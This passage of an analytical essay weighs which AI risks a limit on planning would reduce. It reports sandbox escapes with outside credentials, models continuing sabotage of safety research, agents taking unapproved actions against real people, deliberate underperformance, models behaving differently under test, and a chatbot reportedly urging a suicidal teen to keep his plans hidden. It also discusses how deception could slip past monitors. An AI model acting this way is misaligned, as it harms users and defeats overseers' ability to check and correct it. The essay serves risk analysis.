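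No federal rule requires a notice on AI-generated political ads. States have their own laws, and Franz and Ridout (2026), who help run the Wesleyan project, link the missing notices to this patchwork in *We’ve tracked \$80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. In *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, Goldin (2026) also found that disclosure was still lacking despite the state laws.

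Many of these ads weren't lies, since the count includes ads that used AI only to replace stock footage of, say, a handshake. Others were much worse, such as an ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas. It showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a speech about God and gender that Talarico never gave.

Talarico won, and Republicans lost heavily elsewhere too. Those results fit the headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, and are fair evidence against a large effect. They can't rule out a small one, because nobody knows how the candidates would have done without the ads, and a fraction of a percent can decide a close race. Ridout also told Rogelberg that voters may absorb a false claim even when they recognise the video as AI, and that some may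 stop believing anything. We can learn very little about that loss of trust from election results.

Better planning by the AI would help these campaigns only a little, because people already write the script, choose the target and buy the airtime. The campaigns paid \$137 million to show the ads, about \$620,000 per video, so cheaper filming hardly changes their budgets. Lower filming costs matter more to someone who posts fakes for free.

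### Chatbots and vulnerable people

Chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o so flattering that people could get it to endorse almost anything, and withdrew it within days. The company later said it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The flattery came from this training and didn't require the model to plan.

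A chatbot's agreement can be dangerous when the user is in crisis. Carlini describes a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT for a long time. According to their complaint, when the boy wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, the chatbot urged him to keep it hidden. Other families filed seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025. In a similar case against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims go forward, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026. The complaints contain only one side's account, and the cause of a suicide is very hard to prove. But a reply like the one the parents describe is plainly harmful, whatever else was going on in the boy's life.

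In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These numbers measure how many vulnerable people talk to the chatbot, not how many it harms, and many of them would have been in distress anyway. But as with careless agents, a low failure rate can still hurt many people. If ChatGPT responded badly to one in a thousand of the 1.2 million, that would affect 1,200 people a week.

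Controlled studies have measured milder effects. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere found that 11 leading models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than people did. They then randomly assigned participants to discuss a personal conflict with an agreeable or a less agreeable model. Those who used the agreeable model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person, yet they rated its answers as better and trusted it more. This preference helps explain why market pressure alone may not correct sycophancy.

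The evidence on dependence is weaker. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the kind of conversation but let participants choose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

The harm in all these cases comes from one bad reply, or from many replies that are each a little too agreeable. Better planning alone would not make a model disagree when it should. If a company rewarded its model for keeping people talking, better planning could make the harm worse, because the model could work towards that goal over weeks. Other abilities might help, though. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can weaken during long conversations, and a model that kept better track of what a user had told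 it might recognise a crisis sooner.

### Trusted advice and automatic decisions

In a case that American doctors reported in 2025, a 60-year-old man replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had given a warning. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT, it suggested bromide as a substitute without a specific health warning.

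Better models don't automatically solve this problem. Researchers at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the 2024 models they tested named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a group who used whatever they normally would. Participants often left out important details and couldn't pick the right suggestion from several. The novices in the biology studies also got less from their models than the models could provide.

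Users' trust can also cancel a gain in accuracy. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and its users catch nine in ten errors, so they act on bad advice in 2% of cases. If a newer model is wrong only 5% of the time, but users trust it so much that they catch only half of its errors, they act on bad advice in 2.5% of cases.

People follow biased recommendations. Researchers at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job applicants of different races with the help of a simulated AI. Without AI advice, the participants favoured white and non-white applicants equally. When the AI was severely biased towards one group, they followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. Requiring a person to approve each decision is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

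Scale makes such bias more serious. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software, to proceed on behalf of job applicants over 40 across the country. The applicants allege that its screening tools discriminate by age, which Workday denies. The company told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period at issue.

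Software can cause serious harm without being intelligent. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's income for the year, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the benefits they had claimed. Someone who earned A\$26,000 in the first half of the year and correctly claimed benefits while out of work in the second half would appear to have earned A\$1,000 every fortnight, and therefore to owe money. The government unlawfully claimed about A\$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

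A system that could plan wouldn't have improved Robodebt, because the fault was in the rule officials chose. More accurate software could prevent some errors of this kind, but making a single accurate judgement is a different ability from planning a long series of steps.

### Handing over control one decision at a time

Robodebt's victims could sue, and eventually they won. Several writers worry that people could gradually lose the means to correct such systems without any machine deciding to take control.

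In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Someone trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it helps the persuader more than it helps Bob. Similarly, police forces could reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, and companies could raise profits by manipulating customers. People would fix the worst cases for a while, but Christiano fears that society will eventually become too complicated to fix and drift towards whatever its measurements reward, perhaps without a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

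The flattering version of GPT-4o was a small example of this kind of harm. Training on thumbs-up ratings, which are easy to collect, produced a model that pleased users without helping them. OpenAI withdrew it quickly because the flattery was absurd, but might not have bothered to remove a milder version.

Christiano's story could begin with quite limited machines, because trial and error doesn't require planning, but it's less clear that such machines could bring about its later stages. Christiano expects human reasoning to lose to "sophisticated, systematized manipulation and deception", and a system that outmanoeuvres regulators for years sounds like a good planner, even if it learned to do so by trial and error. The other half of the essay certainly needs capable machines. In it, training happens to produce systems that seek influence and behave well until people depend on them too heavily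 to recover from a widespread failure. Such systems would need a detailed understanding of the world, much as Carlsmith's argument requires, so they couldn't exist if machine competence had a low enough ceiling.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) attributes the harm to competition. In the main story, software learns to do managers' jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. They also sell people wonderful goods at low prices, so nobody can show a court that the companies do harm. By the time people realise that the companies' goals differ from their own, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, water and air that people need.

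Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of falling behind, and it ends the same way each time. A "robust agent-agnostic process", the term in the title, is one that reaches the same result even if the participants or their roles change. For example, a group walking to a restaurant will get there even if one member wanders off or a different person leads. Likewise, fixing one AI system or company wouldn't help much if competition replaced it with another, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure. But although the retellings change who does each job, they all assume that machines are able to do it. Every version begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with "planning capabilities".

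Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most thorough account of such harms in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't work without people. This dependence gives ordinary citizens a power they rarely notice. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour.

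If machines did most of the work, people would lose the power they have because their labor is needed. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes. A government couldn't easily solve this by taxing AI companies to support people without jobs, because those people would come to depend on the state just when it had stopped depending on them. People might stay comfortable but lose their influence over where society is going. In a worse outcome, they couldn't afford land or energy because using both for machines would be more profitable. This could happen without any AI seeking power, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

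### Would a competence ceiling stop this?

According to Kulveit and colleagues, the loss of influence is "centrally driven by having more competitive machine alternatives to humans" in almost every role, so it depends on the machines being good. The paper contrasts AI with earlier inventions such as the calculator, which took over narrow tasks and let people move on to more complicated ones. Machines that couldn't manage long or unfamiliar projects would be more like those inventions, because they would leave people plenty of work to move on to. Labour's share of American income stayed near 60% through more than a century of such inventions.

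That is a serious weakness in the argument if there is a ceiling, but an employer doesn't need a machine that is as good as a person. It needs one that is cheaper after it has paid for the mistakes. If a task costs $w$ to do, goes wrong with probability $e$ and does damage $D$ when it does, and the employer bears a share $s$ of that damage, the employer's cost is

$$w + s\,e\,D$$

Suppose a clerk costs \$10 per case and gets 2% wrong, a machine costs 10 cents and gets 10% wrong, and each error does \$500 of damage. An employer who bears all the damage pays \$20 per case with the clerk and \$50.10 with the machine, and keeps the clerk. An employer who bears only a tenth of it pays \$11 and \$5.10, and switches. The total cost per case then rises from \$20 to \$50.10. With these numbers, an employer who bears less than about a quarter of the damage saves money by choosing the machine. Robodebt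 was roughly like this, since the people who received the letters had to prove that they didn't owe the money.

Machines that do a job poorly can still replace people when the machines' errors harm someone other than those who chose to use them. Good liability law would prevent some of this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies such risks and lists the competence involved in gradual loss of control as "variable", but its example of the process begins with AI capable enough for widespread use.

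A ceiling on AI's planning ability would also protect some people more than others. The work left for people would need long plans, and executives, senior officials and generals probably do much of that work. Clerks, drivers and junior programmers could still lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. Most people might then lose control to a small number of others, even though humanity as a whole would keep it.

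The available hiring figures fit several explanations. In August 2025, Stanford economists found in payroll records that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022, while older workers in the same jobs had seen no such fall. But interest rates had risen sharply at about the same time, and technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. In October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab found no sign that AI had disrupted the labour market as a whole. Models have improved a great deal since both studies, so neither is much of a guide to the next few years. Even if AI caused the whole 13% fall, taking over some junior work is far from replacing people in almost every role.

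A fall in junior hiring could be harmful even if there is a ceiling on what AI can do. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and students have less reason to invest in skills that they *expect* machines to take over. Carlini notes that senior engineers start out as junior ones, but that companies tend to put this quarter's profit ahead of having experts in ten years. If machines never became able to do the senior work, companies that had stopped training beginners would find this out when their experts retired.

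### Serious or catastrophic?

Fake nudes, bad medical advice and unfair debt letters can ruin lives, but someone could still object that these harms aren't catastrophic, because societies have survived worse. Carlini partly agrees, and would advise researchers to leave the more speculative dangers alone if models stopped improving soon, because today's models don't threaten humanity's existence.

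The usual reply is that smaller harms accumulate. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises a version by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights each weaken society until some shock brings it down. For this to happen, the harms have to do more than add up, because people also repair damage. Suppose $D$ is the share of a society's institutions that no longer work, AI breaks a further share $h$ each year, and the institutions that still work repair the others:

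$$\frac{dD}{dt} = h - r\,D\,(1-D)$$

With $r = 0.4$, repair is fastest when half the institutions are broken, and even then it restores only 10% of all institutions a year. If AI breaks 9% a year, the damage settles at about a third. If it breaks 11%, repair can't keep up, and a society that starts with no broken institutions loses all of them in about 40 years. If repair didn't depend on the other institutions and proceeded at $rD$, the same increase from 9% to 11% would raise the level where damage settles from 22.5% to 27.5%.

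The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that small harms accumulate into collapse only if they damage a society's ability to repair itself. Sexual deepfakes are cruel, yet they don't stop courts or parliaments from working, and outrage over them produced a new law. By that standard, voters who no longer believe any evidence, or a generation that never learned its trade, are more worrying because they would make every other problem harder to fix.

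Simple software has also contributed to a catastrophe before. Carlini cites the mass killing of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. The head of the UN's fact-finding mission said that social media had played a "determining role", because disinformation spread so far and so fast there. Soldiers and politicians planned the genocide, while the algorithm only picked which posts people saw. The case therefore shows how much damage one-step software can add to a human plan, but not that it could bring down a society alone.

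Jedlička's main objection to the gradual scenarios is that they show people sliding towards disaster without resisting. The scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that makes them better, although people organise, vote, strike and change their minds. There are already some signs of resistance. Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans, including 63% of Republicans, opposed building data centres in their area. Resistance could lower $h$ well before the damage became irreversible, which makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely than the scenarios imply.

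But Jedlička doesn't find this wholly reassuring, because resistance can turn into serious conflict. People act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. A country could fall into such conflict over jobs that people expected machines to take, even if a competence ceiling meant that the machines never could.

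## Which risks a limit on planning would reduce

Suppose researchers found that language models do have a competence ceiling. Some disasters would become much less likely, and others would hardly be affected. Three questions separate them reasonably well:

- Who supplies the plan, the machine or a person?
- How many dependent steps have to go right before the harm is impossible to undo?
- What does a failed attempt cost?

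A limit on planning protects people best when the AI has to plan alone, the attack takes many steps, and one failure exposes the whole attempt. The total length of an attack matters less than the longest stretch the AI must complete without help. If an attack has 60 dependent steps and a model can manage only 20, the model would fail alone. But if a person reviews the results after every ten steps and decides what to do next, the model never has to manage more than ten in a row, and the limit makes no difference.

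### Takeover and long deceptions

A limit on planning would reduce the risk of AI takeover more than any other risk. In Baum's and Carlsmith's accounts, the AI makes the plan itself, has to carry it out against people who resist, and risks being switched off if they notice an early failure. A low enough limit that applied to whole systems as well as single models would nearly eliminate this risk.

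Deceiving overseers for a long time is similar, because the machine has to keep its story consistent in everything they might check. If each check has a 1% chance of exposing it, its chance of passing 500 checks is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If each check has a 0.1% chance, the machine passes all 500 about 61% of the time. The chance of exposure depends partly on how good the checks are and partly on how well the machine anticipates them, which takes planning.

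The checks on AI agents seem to be getting worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studies how easily a monitor can catch an agent doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another language model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

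Models also notice when someone is testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment. That doesn't mean it behaved differently as a result. But a model could behave better whenever a situation looked like a test without any long plan. It would only need to recognise the situation, and approximate retrieval is good at recognising familiar situations. A ceiling on planning would therefore make long deceptions harder, but it wouldn't make test results trustworthy.

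AISI has also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and found none that did so unprompted. However, when the researchers gave models work in which sabotage had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. A model that continues someone else's sabotage doesn't have to think of it, so a limit on planning would do less to prevent this than to prevent sabotage that a model began itself. AISI cautions that its methods for measuring this are still in development.

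### How close current models are to loss of control

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's system card.

Part of the evidence comes from tests in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep an agent away from everything else. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox to see whether Mythos 5.2 would take advantage. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that it did so less than earlier models. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

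Weaker planning can't explain that drop, because Mythos 5.2 is the more capable model. It was presumably less inclined to break out, and Baum's formula counts that inclination as part of the probability that a system would take over if it could. Developers can therefore reduce some of the risk without limiting planning. But inclinations are harder to measure than abilities, and Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

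Monitoring of models in use avoids some of this problem. In September, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. The misbehaviour it did find, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, was aimed at finishing the user's task. This is good evidence about common behaviour, but it would not include deception that worked. In April, according to the changelog of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company had tested only one key component of its monitoring system against deliberate attack.

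Outside investigators have been somewhat less reassuring. METR, which had access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that agents plausibly had both the motive and the ability to start a small rogue deployment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case from its own laboratory. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking skills and found that agents had taken unapproved action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so ordinary users would not see quite the same behaviour. Still, the agents continued for some time, and AISI found out because it was monitoring the network.

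The most worrying recent account concerns models that outsiders can't test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that the companies have found those models hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. These are opinions, mostly from unnamed people, but those people have seen the models. A limit on planning would help only if the trouble is long-term planning, and we can't tell from the article whether it is that or a willingness to take obvious shortcuts.

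### Self-replication

A model replicates itself if it copies itself to new computers and keeps running there without permission. It must first get its weights, the numbers that make up the model, out of a guarded system. Then it must find and pay for computers powerful enough to run them, and start again elsewhere when somebody shuts a copy down. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), says there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. But AISI's report is a year old, and models have improved a lot since.

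A limit on planning should help a lot against a model that tries to escape from a company's servers by itself. It would help much less with models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody has to steal those weights. A person could also write the code for copying the model in advance, as virus writers do, and the model would only have to follow a script.

### Automated AI research

AI research takes planning too, but a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time, and researchers can check many results quickly. People can also choose the research direction and leave the work to the model. Weak planning is therefore a much smaller obstacle to AI research than to a takeover.

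The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the gain to AI assistance, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the previous one.

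These numbers are rough. The pace was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But even the lower figures would be a real acceleration, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing for another year.

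People still direct this research, and METR's other tests found that agents are weak at strategic judgement. A limit on planning might therefore keep AI from running a research programme alone, but it would not stop AI from speeding one up. Faster research could also end the limit sooner. If overcoming it would have taken researchers ten years at the old pace, it would take five at twice the pace. Faster work on well-defined tasks may not speed up breakthroughs, but a limit that arises from today's methods is unreliable while AI is helping people to replace those methods.

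### Harms in which the machine plans less

A limit on planning would reduce the risk of **biological misuse** more than some risks and less than others. A person supplies the goal and most of the plan, but there are many steps, and a failed one can waste weeks of work or injure the attacker. If a model never learned to plan well, novices would still have to do the work that most of them failed at in the laboratory trials, while a trained group would need less help with it.

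Anthropic's newest exercise suggests that current models are still weakest at judging what will work. Participants had 16 hours to work on one of two research scenarios, one of which was about viruses that infect bacteria. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic describes the model as very good at reviewing literature but poor at judging how new an idea is or which technical details matter.

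How much a limit on AI planning would reduce the risk of cyberattacks depends on the target. It would hardly hinder someone willing to rob any company, but it would help protect a single well-guarded network unless a skilled person is directing the attack.

Among **accidents**, a limit on planning might stop break-ins like the one at the Medicare portal, but it would do little about blunders like the deleted Replit database.

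Persuasion mostly takes one message or one picture, but a campaign to influence a particular official may last months and change tactics as the official reacts. A limit on planning would make such a campaign harder for an AI acting alone, though human spies already know how to run one.

**Structural risk** is the hardest to classify because a limit on planning would reduce only some of it. A limit would do nothing to stop trading programs from triggering one another, but it would slow the gradual loss of human influence and might stop that loss before it is complete.

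| Risk | Who supplies the plan | Dependent steps before lasting harm | Cost of a failed attempt | Effect of a limit on planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI systems | The machine | Very many, against opposition | Discovery and shutdown | Strongly limited |
| Long deception of overseers | The machine | Many | Discovery | Strongly limited |
| Self-replication from a guarded system | The machine | Several to escape, many to survive | Discovery | Strongly limited |
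| AI research run without people | The machine | Many, but often easy to check | Computing time | Partly limited |
| Biological attack | Mostly a person | Many | Time, materials, perhaps injury | Partly limited |
| Break-in at a well-guarded target | A person or the machine | Many | Often discovery | Partly limited |
| Agent overstepping its permissions | The machine | A few | Usually little | Partly limited |
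| Gradual loss of human influence | Nobody | Many, over years | Often falls on other people | Partly limited |
| Mass hacking and fraud | A person | Few for each victim | Almost nothing | Hardly limited |
| Agent blunders | Nobody | Often one | None; the blunder is the harm | Hardly limited |
| Fake images and flattering chatbots | A person or nobody | One | Almost nothing | Hardly limited |
| Programs that set each other off | Nobody | One or two each | None; nobody is attempting it | Hardly limited |

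The ratings are judgements based on a low planning limit. If models could manage 5,000 steps but not 50,000, only the top few rows would change much. The last column does not measure how bad each harm is.

### Competence is broader than planning

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Ze Shen Chin, offers a different classification, which at first seems to contradict this one. Chin describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions:

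- **Intent:** whether anyone means to do harm.
- **Competency:** whether the harm comes from what a model can do or from its failures.
- **Entity:** whether people or AI systems cause it.
- **Polarity:** whether one agent causes it or several do by interacting.
- **Linearity:** whether it follows a direct chain or involves feedback.
- **Reach:** whether it affects outsiders.
- **Order:** whether it is a direct effect or a knock-on one.

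Chin's summary table marks four of the six risks as "competent". These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), cyberattacks, sudden loss of control and gradual loss of control. The other two, environmental and geopolitical risk, are "variable". A reader could conclude that AI must plan well before any of the first four can happen.

Chin calls a risk competent when a model succeeds at something people don't want, and answering a dangerous question correctly is enough. In the paper's biological example, the hazard is a biological design tool, software that helps design things such as proteins. Such a tool can do this very well without planning anything. Chin ties competence to making and carrying out plans only for sudden loss of control.

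Chin's treatment of gradual loss of control supports this reading. Chin rates the competency for this risk as variable in the text, though as competent in the table, and compares the risk to the 2010 Flash Crash, which no program planned. Chin compares the other three risks to the 2001 anthrax letters, Stuxnet and the 1973 coup in Chile, all of which people planned.

The entity column is more relevant to who supplies the plan. It lists humans for CBRN, AI for sudden loss of control, and "variable" for cyberattacks and gradual loss of control, which broadly agrees with the table above. However, Chin rates none of the six risks as "incompetent", so the list leaves out catastrophes that begin with a mistake. Chin doesn't claim that the list is complete.

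### What experts worry about most

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

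For each risk, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, meaning more than a million deaths, more than \$100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. They gave one estimate assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and another assuming that they take practical, cost-effective measures. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, plus misalignment. The study didn't ask about planning, so the last column isn't from it.

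| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, current practice | With practical measures | Dependence on the machine's planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Mixed |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Partial, since people direct the AI |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | Partial |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | Strong |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | Weak |
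| False information | 12.8% | 5 to 10% | Weak |

The "dangerous capabilities" category is mixed because it includes deception, political strategy and self-proliferation as well as weapons development. Under "competitive dynamics", companies or countries release unsafe systems because they are racing one another, and humans do the planning.

A limit on planning would leave most of these risks in place. Even if it removed misalignment entirely, five of the six categories would remain, and three of those five would shrink only partly, if at all. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation with 22%.

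The exact order means little because the estimates overlap. The 95% interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation. The probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that the experts were not forecasters with a track record and that they rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that worry them most.

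On the study's scale, a \$100 billion loss (about a third of one percent of a year's American output) counts as catastrophic, just as human extinction would. This matters especially for judging a limit on planning, because the risk it would reduce most, takeover, has the worst possible outcome. The study gives takeover less weight than someone mainly concerned about extinction would. A limit could leave the number of AI catastrophes almost unchanged and still remove much of the chance of the worst one.

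### Thresholds in rules and company policies

Rules for advanced AI usually require a developer to take extra steps once a model crosses a threshold. Some thresholds concern knowledge, meaning how much a model helps a person who wants to do harm, and others concern autonomy, meaning what it can do alone. A limit on planning would matter for the autonomy thresholds and much less for the knowledge thresholds.

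The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Chin lists its four systemic risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In the version published in July 2025, the CBRN entry is about lowering the barriers for malicious people, which is mainly a matter of knowledge. The loss-of-control entry covers deception, self-replication and the autonomous improvement of AI, so it depends on autonomy. Cyber offence involves both knowledge and autonomy, since it covers help for attackers and automated attacks. Harmful manipulation fits neither category well, because a model can persuade people without secret knowledge or working alone for long. The code lets companies define the exact levels of risk themselves.

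The AI Act also has a simpler trigger. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Because this trigger measures size, it would apply to a huge model whether it planned well or badly.

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new kinds. Both concern the help a model gives people, although CB-2 depends on whether a model could replace scarce experts, including their judgement about what will work. Separate parts of the policy, on automated research and alignment, concern autonomy. Other companies' policies also cover both help and autonomy. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "high" level for biology if it meaningfully helps novices make known threats. It can reach the "critical" level by completing the whole process with laboratory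 equipment and no human help. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year included a level for models able to reason about undermining human control.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The safeguards restrict what Fable will help with in those two fields, but they don't make it any worse at planning.

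Autonomy thresholds are proving harder to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR says that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but accepts that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached CB-2, while asking what score would have counted as reaching it. Anthropic has also moved away from relying on yes-or-no thresholds. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview was the first under a new version of the policy that puts more emphasis on an overall assessment of risk.

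Relaxing the knowledge thresholds would be a mistake even if regulators came to believe in a ceiling on planning, because a model that never learned to plan could still cross them. The autonomy thresholds would be easy to keep, since models below the ceiling would rarely reach them, and a model that did reach one would be the clearest sign that the belief was wrong. Neither kind of threshold does much to prevent blunders or fake images, which call for rules about how people use AI, such as requirements for backups, limits on what agents can access, quick removal of abusive pictures, and liability for employers who let a machine make bad decisions about other people.

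### How a ceiling could mislead people

People might treat a real limit on planning as a reason to trust AI systems with more. Suppose a company's agent makes a serious mistake on one task in 1,000, and human reviewers catch nine out of ten of those mistakes, so one task in 10,000 ends badly. The company then learns that the agent can't carry out a long plan, decides that it can't be dangerous and drops the review, so one task in 1,000 ends badly. The limit would have to prevent nine in ten of the mistakes to make up for the missing reviewers. If most of the mistakes were single wrong commands, it would not prevent that many.

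An agent can also sometimes complete tasks longer than its measured limit. METR's curve for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was a little over two hours, gives it about a 9% chance of completing a task that would take a person a 40-hour week. That figure extrapolates far beyond the tasks METR could measure well, and real performance might fall off faster. But if it is roughly right, a bank that assumed an agent could not do jobs longer than two hours would be unprepared for the occasional success, which might be the case it most needed to watch for.

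An owner who knows only an agent's average performance also can't tell whether the next task is one that it always fails. People handle predictable limits well. A crane operator, for example, can read the maximum load off a plate. An AI agent's owner has no equivalent, and may learn where the limit is only when the agent fails halfway through a job, after deleting the old records.

Tests could also underestimate how well a model can plan. CMS notes that models can deliberately underperform when someone prompts them to, although AISI had not seen them do it spontaneously. A more ordinary cause is testing a model without the tools or checking programs it would have in practice, as in the 2023 planning tests. A developer who wants to release a product has little reason to look hard for abilities that would bring stricter rules. Once people have given agents access on the assumption that they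 can't plan, withdrawing that access after a better model arrives would mean rebuilding the work that depends on it.

A company with good evidence of a limit on how well its agent can plan could reasonably spend less on looking for secret long-term schemes. It would still have good reason to review the agent's individual commands.
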